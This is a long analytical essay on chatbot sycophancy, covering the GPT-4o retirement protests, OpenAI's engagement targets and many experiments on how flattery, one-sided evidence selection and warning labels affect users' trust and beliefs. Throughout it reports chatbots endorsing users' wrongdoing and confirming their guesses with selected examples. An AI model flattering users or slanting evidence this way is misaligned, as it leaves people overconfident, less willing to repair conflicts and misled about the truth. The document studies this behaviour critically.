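On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users hated it and found it colder and harsher, as Fortune (2025) reported, and one student told Altman that it was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". By 11 August, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

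Posts from August 2025 suggest that users wanted GPT-4o back for several reasons, not simply for the flattery that had drawn complaints in April. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work, with 6% doing both. One user responded to the claim that GPT-5 was smarter by writing that "A lot of smart people are assholes". Some people had built their working methods around GPT-4o's habits, including one who called it a partner in a creative business. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model.

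*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This fits many of the posts, but not the complaints about disrupted work. Grief and inconvenience are also different from trust, since a person can miss a chatbot's company while knowing that its praise means little.

HH, the version users mocked in April, had been gone for more than three months by August, so the people asking for GPT-4o back wanted a different version. The two protests may also have involved different people, since nobody has tracked individual users from April to August. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, so they can explain why some people protested but not how many users agreed with the protesters.

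The protest continued after OpenAI restored the model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Some of the later anger was about ChatGPT switching models partway through sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI confirmed in September that this could happen. The hashtag attracts people who want to keep the model, so these posts can't show how other users felt.

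On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more warmth and control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries estimated that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT's default model each day, so 0.1% would be several hundred thousand.

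The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users and the 0.1% is a share of all users. If 5% of users had been able to select it, for example, 0.1% of the total would be 2% of those with a choice. That would still be a small minority, but many people keep whatever model a product offers by default, so the low figure is weak evidence that users had tired of GPT-4o's manner.

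### How Reddit users caught the flattery

Public complaints can at least show how people who notice flattery detect it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The posts and comments come from 54,014 users and date from July to December 2025.

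Some users recognised stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of every answer. Others tested ChatGPT on material whose quality they already knew. A startup founder who relied on it for advice proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Some people pretended to be somebody else to keep the chatbot from siding with them. Others put the same question to another chatbot, searched for the answer or looked in books. Users also found that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they reworded a question, on subjects including dental care and cars.

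Most of these methods require a comparison that ordinary use doesn't provide. Stock compliments are easier to notice, so users may detect praise sooner than they detect a model changing its position to match theirs, although the change in position usually does more damage to the advice.

Many users wrote instructions asking for criticism, or phrased questions to hide the answer they hoped for. One had learned to skip the compliments, and another had stopped talking to AI about personal matters. The startup founder described both configuring ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and switching to Grok, a rival chatbot. These reactions don't all imply the same loss of trust, since a person who skips the compliments may still trust the rest of the answer.

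Noshin and colleagues also describe a user who believed in a project because ChatGPT had encouraged it, then gave it up after learning that the chatbot flattered everyone. The user wrote, "I can't tell what's real anymore." The discovery damaged the user's confidence in their own judgement as well as in the chatbot.

To estimate how common such reactions were, the researchers counted posts and comments containing particular words:

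| Subject | Estimated share of discussions |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour | 9.96% |
| Serious concern about sycophancy | 9.46% |
| Instructions intended to reduce sycophancy | 7.97% |
| Addiction or dependence | 1.4% |
| Loss of trust because of sycophancy | 1.29% |

These figures don't measure how many users noticed flattery or stopped trusting ChatGPT. The researchers found the discussions by searching for 73 terms, which included "flattery" and "sycophantic" but also "conversation", "letter", "political" and "press". They set aside irrelevant material when they read closely for themes, but estimated the percentages by matching words across the whole collection, so unrelated posts lower the percentages. It is also unclear whether a "discussion" is a whole thread or a single message, so the 1.29% could mean about 46 threads or about 1,860 posts and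 comments.

Word counts also miss meaning. A list of words about trust could match "I can't trust its evaluation", "I trust it more than my brother" and a sarcastic remark about someone else's faith in the chatbot. Counting emotional words doesn't show whether a sad message is about the chatbot or about a divorce the writer discussed with it.

Forum posts can also misrepresent how many users distrust ChatGPT, because some people are more likely to post than others. If one user in ten distrusts it, and those users are ten times as likely to post as everyone else, they would write 100 posts for every 90 from other users, or about 53% of the total. If most of the distrustful users had left for another chatbot, the forum would underrepresent them instead.

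It would therefore be a mistake to use 1.29% as p, the share of users who have noticed, in the earlier comparison of gains and losses of trust. Doing so would imply, without support, that a user who noticed would have to lose about 78 times as much trust as flattery had gained before average trust fell below that in a candid version. The study also begins two months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

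### What OpenAI measures, and what it has published

After the April update, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let behaviour problems block a model's release, even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It also acknowledged that OpenAI tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published in January 2026, was more categorical: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

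A company can keep that promise and still optimise for engagement, because return visits are a form of engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. In an opinion piece carried by DT Next, a former OpenAI employee argued that the company was probably already pursuing daily use by making its model more flattering. The memo doesn't establish that, since a company can also attract people with better answers. But return visits were among the results that had favoured HH, so a target for daily users keeps some of the same pressure.

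OpenAI reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number at 800 million that autumn. This growth can hide a loss of trust, because new users replace those who leave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that ChatGPT later missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that keeping subscribers remained a challenge. It doesn't connect either problem with flattery, and rivals were gaining ground at the time. The subscription cancellations that Ticong described came after OpenAI had removed the warmer model, so they don't fit a simple account in which users left because of flattery.

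Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% to 46%. Much of this rise came before the April 2025 update, and negative posts about Google became more common too, so flattery is not an obvious cause. Among OpenAI's releases, sentiment worsened most around GPT-5, when the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. Complaints then centred on the loss of GPT-4o and on worse or inconsistent performance. These complaints and discussion of trust and reliability both declined after GPT-5.1.

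Sentiment is an imperfect measure of trust, since a user may be angry about a price or a missing feature without doubting the model's answers. The backlash against the less flattering GPT-5 is still notable, although that model differed from GPT-4o in other ways too.

OpenAI measures users' trust. In March 2026, an update to *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its page about testing advertisements, reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". The company has published no such results for the April update, the months with GG or the switch to GPT-5. Without them, we can't tell from the episode whether noticing flattery lowers trust by more than the flattery had raised it.

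Even OpenAI's private data might not be enough to answer that question. The A/B test could have shown how HH affected trust at first, but the rollback put everyone on the same version within a week. GG remained the default into the summer, long enough for slower effects to appear, but measuring them would have required a similar group of users who kept a more candid version throughout. OpenAI has not described such a group.

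## Experiments on a single conversation: flattery usually raises trust

Researchers outside the AI companies can make the comparison that the GPT-4o episode didn't allow by randomly assigning people to a flattering chatbot or a different one. Most of these experiments cover a single conversation and measure trust a few minutes later. Participants usually trust the flattering chatbot more, but how much more depends heavily on what the researchers compare it with.

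### How often chatbots take the user's side

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%. The human replies came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, so they may be blunter than a friend's advice.

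These rates count only answers that explicitly took a side. A typical model did so on 885 of the questions, fewer than a third. Cheng and colleagues also counted the remaining answers in several ways, and the models still endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

The second test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where voters had blamed the poster. In one example, reprinted by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. That figure is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because on posts selected this way,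 a model that guessed at random would also have cleared half the posters.

The models also endorsed 47% of statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, again counting only answers that took a side.

### When a chatbot tells people they were right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four posts that the forum had condemned and GPT-4o had excused. Some read GPT-4o's excuse. Others read a reply that used the forum's arguments to tell them they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had rewritten this reply in its usual style. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI system.

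In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 7 and everything else on a scale from 1 to 7.

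| Measure | Written dilemmas, varying tone | Written dilemmas, varying source | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

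In the live conversation, the flattering chatbot made people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Their performance trust in it was 8% higher and their moral trust 9% higher, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In the written dilemmas, participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

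The confidence intervals allow a rough conversion into standard deviations. In the live conversation, both kinds of trust and the intention to return rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is closer to a small effect than a large one. People's belief that they were right rose about twice as much, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

In the experiment that varied tone, the effect of flattery on moral trust was 0.57 points smaller when the reply was warm, which would cancel nearly all of the 0.61-point gain. The estimate is imprecise, and its interval just reaches zero. If it is right, a warm reply that criticises can seem about as honest as a warm reply that flatters. Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people thought they had been right.

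People also trusted a reply less when they thought an AI system had written it, by 0.56 points for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust. Yet flattery they attributed to AI changed their view of the dispute about as much as flattery they attributed to a person. A fall in stated trust may therefore protect users less than one would hope.

### Surer, and no closer to the truth

The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Such omissions may matter more than praise. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one that challenged them had the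 opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot's one-sided choice of facts caused the change in attitudes, and its validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

If this holds generally, removing the compliments from a chatbot would make it less pleasant but not much less misleading. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to think they were more intelligent and empathetic than average.

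Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how selected evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose she is trying to discover a rule for sets of three numbers. She has seen 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely: even numbers that rise by two each time, or any three even numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the numbers run from 1 to 20. If order matters and numbers can repeat, 8 sets fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one.

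She tells the chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it gives her another example, 8-10-12. If she assumes that it picked this set at random from all those the true rule allows, the example multiplies the odds of the narrow rule by

(1/8) / (1/1,000) = 125

and she becomes more than 99% sure. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 to fit her guess, and it could have done so under either rule, so the example is no evidence for the narrow one. If the broad rule is true, a random example such as 14-2-8 would almost certainly have shown her that she was wrong.

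A user who guessed the broad rule would get examples of that rule, and would usually become surer of it too. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users state each hypothesis as often as the initial evidence warrants, their average belief stays the same, even though individuals become more certain. The error comes from treating the chatbot's examples as an independent sample, and the argument does not assume that users want to hear agreement.

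To test the idea, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with the help of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then did the same for two more sets that the chatbot supplied.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
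| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the ordinary chatbot, participants found the rule one-fifth as often as with random examples, and became more confident. Another group used a chatbot with instructions to praise their thinking but none about which examples to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, which is closer to the result with contradicting examples than with the ordinary chatbot. The differences among the less successful groups are small and mostly uncertain, but they are consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that the choice of evidence affects beliefs more than praise does.

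The ordinary chatbot's behaviour may have causes other than a habit of pleasing people. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a request for help with a guess as a request to verify the guess. The task was also abstract, and participants had little reason to care about the answer.

The experiment measured people's confidence in their own guesses, not their trust in the chatbot, but that confidence affects whether users can detect flattery. A user who thinks she is nearly always right expects even an honest adviser to agree with her. So if flattery raises people's opinion of their own judgement, they will find a long run of agreement less suspicious, which counts against the claim that users eventually notice flattery.

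### The choice of comparison

Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot took the position that the user had behaved badly, whatever the user described. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the critical replies in the written dilemmas as polite, but they still condemned the user. Part of the gap in trust may therefore come from users' dislike of the critical chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

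One study suggests that the choice of comparison matters a great deal. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that supported their opinion, opposed it or took a balanced position. Average trust was 5.17 for the supportive chatbot and 4.56 for the opposing one, a large difference given that answers varied by about 0.8. The balanced chatbot scored highest, at 5.49. With so few people, its lead over the supportive one could easily be chance, but the study gives no sign that people trusted the supportive chatbot more than the balanced one.

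Researchers would have reported only that people trust agreement if they had left out the balanced chatbot, and probably no clear effect if they had left out the opposing one.

Using an ordinary chatbot as the comparison creates a different problem, since it may already be sycophantic. An experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, illustrates this. According to Lee (2026) in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating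 one.

Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign of harder thinking, which they may be, but people also write more when they are defending themselves. Participants reported their own learning, and the experiment didn't test whether anybody made a better decision. Even so, it casts doubt on treating intention to return as a sign of usefulness, because people felt they had learned most from a different chatbot than the one they most wanted to use again.

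The effect of flattery may also depend on the task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They thought the less sycophantic one offered more alternative ideas and improved their work more. Someone who wants a program to work has a reason to welcome correction, while someone describing a quarrel may not.

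The last claim in the argument about flattery holds only if the loss from noticing, averaged over all users, exceeds the early gain in trust, G. The size of G depends on which chatbot the flattering one is compared with. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, G was about 0.3 standard deviations against a chatbot that always takes the other side. The relevant comparison is with a candid chatbot, which would have told some users that they had behaved well. If G is 0.1 in that comparison, a much smaller loss would outweigh it. If G is zero or negative, as Song and colleagues' averages hint, flattery has no early advantage.

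### Trust in the worse adviser

A person might reasonably trust whichever chatbot gives better advice. In Cheng and colleagues' written dilemmas, the flattering reply was wrong by the rough standard of the forum's verdict. Participants still rated it as better and its source as more capable and more honest. Their trust was therefore badly calibrated, since it was higher for the reply that left them with a worse understanding of the dispute. Someone who thinks the forum is too harsh can dispute this, because a popular vote about manners doesn't establish a fact.

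The live conversations have no such verdict. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had probably behaved well and the critical chatbot misjudged them. Both chatbots took a fixed side regardless of what had happened, so both were useless as judges. Calibrated users who knew this would have had equally little trust in both. The participants' trust instead depended on which side the chatbot took, which is a calibration failure even if the flattering chatbot was right half the time.

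Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the sycophantic ones had presented the facts one-sidedly. Someone who favours stricter gun laws may take a list of arguments for them as a plain account of the evidence. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective at similar rates. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser more objective.

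Users can also trust a chatbot too little. *Invisible Saboteurs* describes a participant who had a mistaken idea of why a machine-learning model performed badly. The chatbot explained that the cause was overfitting, meaning that the model had learned its training data too closely. The participant didn't accept this explanation and rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it.

These people may all have been reasonable. A user who thinks she was probably right has some reason to treat agreement as a sign of competence, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers do. She sees only one conversation, so she can't tell that the chatbot would have agreed with the other person too. The café owner was in the same position until her friend turned up with a second business plan.

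### From a few minutes to several months

These results support the claim that users reward agreement, at least over criticism, but they are weak evidence about whether users will keep doing so. Participants rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, and in the live experiment Cheng and colleagues told participants only afterwards that the chatbot's position had been assigned. The ratings therefore come from people who had little opportunity to notice the flattery, and can't show how much trust they would lose if they noticed it. Sun and Wang's experiment, in which some people had more reason for suspicion, and a three-week study come closer to answering that question.

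Saying that you intend to return is also not the same as returning, because participants in a paid survey can say they would use a chatbot again without ever having to choose it over a rival. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study did choose to interact with the sycophantic chatbots, which is better evidence, but the alternative was a chatbot that disagreed with them.

*When AI Colludes* describes a study of ordinary use, in which researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Rated conversations aren't typical, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any user had come to believe something false. The finding makes the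 laboratory results more believable, but a thumbs-up is also an immediate reaction, so it doesn't show whether those results hold over time.

Most obviously, the experiments leave out the consequences of the advice. Someone who decides not to apologise to a friend may find a week later that the friend has stopped answering her messages. She might then blame the chatbot, or she might take the silence as further proof that the friend was unreasonable and go back to the chatbot for agreement.

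## What happens when users notice, or are told

Some researchers have given participants more reason to suspect flattery by making a chatbot agree with everything, having it change its position mid-conversation, or putting a warning on the screen. Each can damage trust, but the amount varies enormously, and people who trust a chatbot less don't always give its advice less weight.

### A chatbot that agreed with every answer

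Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to praise them, agree with whatever they said and never correct them. Participants gave an initial answer and a final answer to each question. In between, they had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to use it on the other two. They were not allowed to look anything up, but half of each group learned the correct answer after each question.

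Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the agreeable version. The task took less than half an hour, so people can evidently notice blatant agreement quickly and stop using the chatbot because of it.

Carro showed the correct answers to only half the participants, to separate dislike of flattery from dislike of wrong answers. Among the flattered participants, 16 of those who never saw the correct answers followed the chatbot throughout, compared with 13 of those who saw them. Proof that the chatbot was wrong therefore seems to have made little difference, although with groups of about 25, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

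Of those 16 loyal followers, 15 said that the chatbot's answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 blamed its habit of agreeing with them. They relied on it without trusting it, which is possible when a chatbot repeats what users already think. Suppose a participant guesses that Napoleon died in June. The chatbot confirms June, and she gives June as her final answer. Carro's measure counts this as following the chatbot, but she would have given the same answer without it. The weight of advice can't be calculated here because her first estimate and the advice are the same. These 16 people did keep consulting the chatbot, which took little effort and may have been reassuring. One participant said "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

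Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the task. Scores rose among users of ordinary ChatGPT. Among the flattered participants, they fell significantly only for those who had seen the correct answers. This seems to conflict with the 15 complaints, but participants first filled in the questionnaire before using the chatbot, so they may have been rating language models in general. Many blamed this particular version of the chatbot. When Carro asked whether they would use language models again, 38% of the flattered group said they would under different conditions, such as with ordinary ChatGPT. People who notice flattery in one product may therefore switch to another instead of giving up chatbots altogether.

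Carro excluded 70 of the original 170 people, some because they didn't follow the instructions and others because the agreeable chatbot malfunctioned and gave them truthful answers. Excluding so many people can make the two groups differ in ways unrelated to flattery, so the exact size of the gap in trust is doubtful. The chatbot was also extreme in both tone and substance, and Carro points out that the experiment can't show which of the two reduced people's trust.

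### How praise gives agreement away

Sun and Wang varied a chatbot's tone and substance separately. They had 224 people in the United States discuss driverless cars with it, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either moved to the participant's position or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the participant or stayed neutral and professional in tone.

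Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far the chatbot's responses seemed artificial, insincere or a pretence to please them. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to produce a score for authenticity:

| Tone | Moved to the participant's position | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic than presenting both sides if it also praised them, but more authentic if it didn't. It scored highest when it dropped its balanced position without complimenting them.

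The participants' comments help to explain this. Of those whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. A few people with the neutral, agreeing chatbot credited themselves for its agreement, including one who thought it had changed its view because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Participants' average rating of how much the chatbot had adjusted its views to theirs was only 4.58 when it adjusted them completely, compared with 4.01 when it didn't adjust them at all.

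The effect on authenticity is small, with the combination of tone and position accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores that other factors don't explain. Judging by the standard errors, neither the 0.48-point drop with praise nor the 0.38-point rise without it would be statistically significant alone. The difference between these two changes is significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.033). Sun and Wang also tested only one topic, which they chose because opinion on it was evenly divided. It matters less to most people's identity than politics does. The neutral chatbot was also more formal than the complimentary one, so informality may have caused some of the suspicion.

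Sun and Wang estimated how much of this carried over to trust. The effect of agreement through authenticity was lower with praise than without it, by 0.16 points for trust in the chatbot's competence, 0.14 points for emotional trust and 0.12 points for the intention to keep using it. But agreement also left people less annoyed and less inclined to look for flaws, which went with an increase of 0.25 points in trust in the chatbot's competence.

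If the 0.16 points are divided in proportion to the gaps in authenticity, agreeing while praising lowers trust by about 0.09 points through lost authenticity, much less than the 0.25 points it adds by reducing annoyance. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from separate statistical models, but it suggests that a chatbot can seem insincere and still gain trust overall.

Other studies also find that an obsequious manner arouses more suspicion than agreement does. In the experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious they found it, with correlations of around −0.3, but their trust was almost unrelated to how uncritically they thought it agreed with them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", and their ratings of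 sycophancy rose most sharply between supportive replies and openly sycophantic ones. In most conditions, replies also seemed less warm once they became sycophantic.

Agreement can be very hard to detect when it comes without praise. *Invisible Saboteurs* compared two chatbots that differed in whether they endorsed a novice's mistakes about machine learning, not in how much they flattered. Participants closed about 49% of the gap between a faulty program's score and a repaired one's when they used the less sycophantic chatbot, but only about 5% with the more sycophantic one. All 24 participants used both chatbots, one after the other, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and only 7 could describe a difference related to sycophancy. Some noticed that one session had gone worse but blamed their own questions.

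### Warning labels

If users often don't notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them, the obvious remedy is to tell them. In June 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues published the largest test of this idea. Their 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with the same chatbot, which always took their side. Some saw one of three banners above the conversation throughout. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated this warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing.

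The first banner had no detectable effect on anything. The table gives the effects of the other two in standard deviations, compared with no banner. The figures in the last two rows are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
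| Intention to return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, which used the same kind of chatbot, flattery raised moral trust and performance trust by about 0.3 standard deviations each, and people's belief that they were right by about 0.6, compared with criticism. Relative to those effects, the warnings removed about half of the gain in moral trust, a third of the gain in performance trust and perhaps a seventh of the gain in people's belief that they were right. This comparison is rough because the experiment that tested the warnings had no chatbot that disagreed with people.

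Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it suggests for people's belief that they were right. That belief fell by almost as much as performance trust did, but only the fall in performance trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.15, and their margins of error allow for a fall of up to 0.20 in this belief, so a useful benefit remains possible. The conclusion is better supported for willingness to make amends, where both estimates are close to zero and the longer warning almost certainly did not produce an improvement of 0.15.

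A warning could well lower trust without reducing the advice's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues found that none of the banners changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and they suggest that flattery may work through these feelings. They also point out that people readily accept that others are susceptible to a bias but doubt that they are themselves. Chan and Sengupta's shoppers similarly kept some of their liking for a store after correcting for its flattery.

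The wording of the warning may matter too. A user warned that a chatbot agrees with people "even when you are wrong" still doesn't know whether she is wrong this time. If she fully believes the warning, she should disregard the chatbot's agreement, but that only returns her to the opinion she held before the conversation. She may also still find the chatbot's arguments for her side convincing, whatever she thinks of their source.

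Lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In discussing warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, which, as its title indicates, would also prohibit features considered unsafe for minors. They say recent proposals focus mainly on telling people that a chatbot is AI, but this was the only label that had no effect in their experiment.

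One reason AI labels have little effect is that people already know they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. At least 98% of those who saw no label knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Support for the policy in this group rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, and it rose by almost the same amount, 13.1 points, among people who saw a prominent AI label. Another group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they found the chatbot colder and the conversation more manipulative.

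Sufficiently specific disclosure can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence, which fits Friestad and Wright's idea that people defend themselves once they recognise what a persuader is trying to do. Flattery is a harder case because a user can resist a persuader by keeping her original opinion, but a flatterer encourages her to go further in the direction she already favoured. An equally specific label would also be difficult to write for a commercial chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot was explicitly instructed to treat users' actions as justified, and a banner could have quoted that instruction. In most products the tendency to agree comes from training, so the company has no such instruction to quote.

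### People who recognise flattery and still like it

Interviews show more directly what people think of flattery once they have recognised it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) showed 34 people, mostly students in their twenties, pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one not. In one pair, the manipulative answer gave the user a flatteringly high estimate of their IQ. Half of the participants identified it as manipulative without help, whereas 31 identified an answer that slipped in recommendations for products on Amazon.

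People also judged the two tactics differently after recognising them. Of the 25 who eventually recognised the flattery, some apparently only after the interviewer had explained it, 8 still preferred the flattering answer. Only 1 of 31 preferred the answer with product recommendations. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Another didn't fully believe the IQ estimate but still found it satisfying. The contrast supports the idea that people mind a tactic more when its motive is obvious.

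Other participants reacted much as the argument about flattery predicts. One had found it heart-warming when a chatbot congratulated a user on stopping their medication, but felt deceived once she read the more careful answer. She needed the second answer to see what was wrong with the first, just as the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study mostly noticed ChatGPT's flattery by making comparisons.

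People who have used a chatbot for months may easily recognise its flattery but find it no easier to resist. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and asked some of them to keep diaries for four weeks. Several called their chatbot a yes-man, and many had written instructions telling it not to "glaze" (flatter) them. One woman had realised that it would tell her she was right whatever she said, and was trying not to get caught up in that. She thought she could easily have been drawn in if she had been in a worse state. A man who had created a romantic companion knew that the program didn't care about him, but his heart still beat faster when he talked to it.

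These people carried on partly because some couldn't afford therapy and others didn't want to burden their friends. Vecchione and colleagues argue that this continued use is not evidence of trust. The study shows that people can notice flattery and carry on, but because all the participants were regular users when they joined, it can't show how many others had noticed and left.

### Why the effects differ so much

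The gap between 47 and 29 people in Carro's experiment converts to an effect of roughly d = 1.3, about seven times the largest effect of a warning label on trust. The ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because Carro's figure measures behaviour while the warning-label figure comes from a questionnaire. But the experiments also differ in ways that should affect how much trust people lose.

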